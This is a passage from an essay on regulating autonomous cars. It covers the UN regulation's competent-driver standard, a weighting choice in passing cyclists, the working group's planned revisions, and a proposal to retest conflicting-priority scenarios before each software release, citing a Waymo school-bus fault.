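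These rules all focus on safety, and the cyclist case shows why that isn't enough to keep a car's priorities up to date. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the UN regulation requires a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Competent drivers disagree about whether to cross the line, as the Delft experts did, so a car could meet this standard with W at 39 or at 41. To revise W, the public would need figures on waiting times, passing distances and broken traffic rules, including from trips where nobody was hurt.

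The UN working group that drafted the rules has a list of subjects to return to, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*. The list includes remote assistance, which the first version doesn't address; in-service monitoring, which needs improvement; and system updates. A regulator could require companies to rerun a fixed set of tests in which priorities conflict before every release, whichever part of the software has changed, and to report any case where the car now behaves differently. If those tests had included a car waiting for a school bus while possibly blocking it, Waymo might have found its August 2025 fault before any child had to cross in front of one of its cars.
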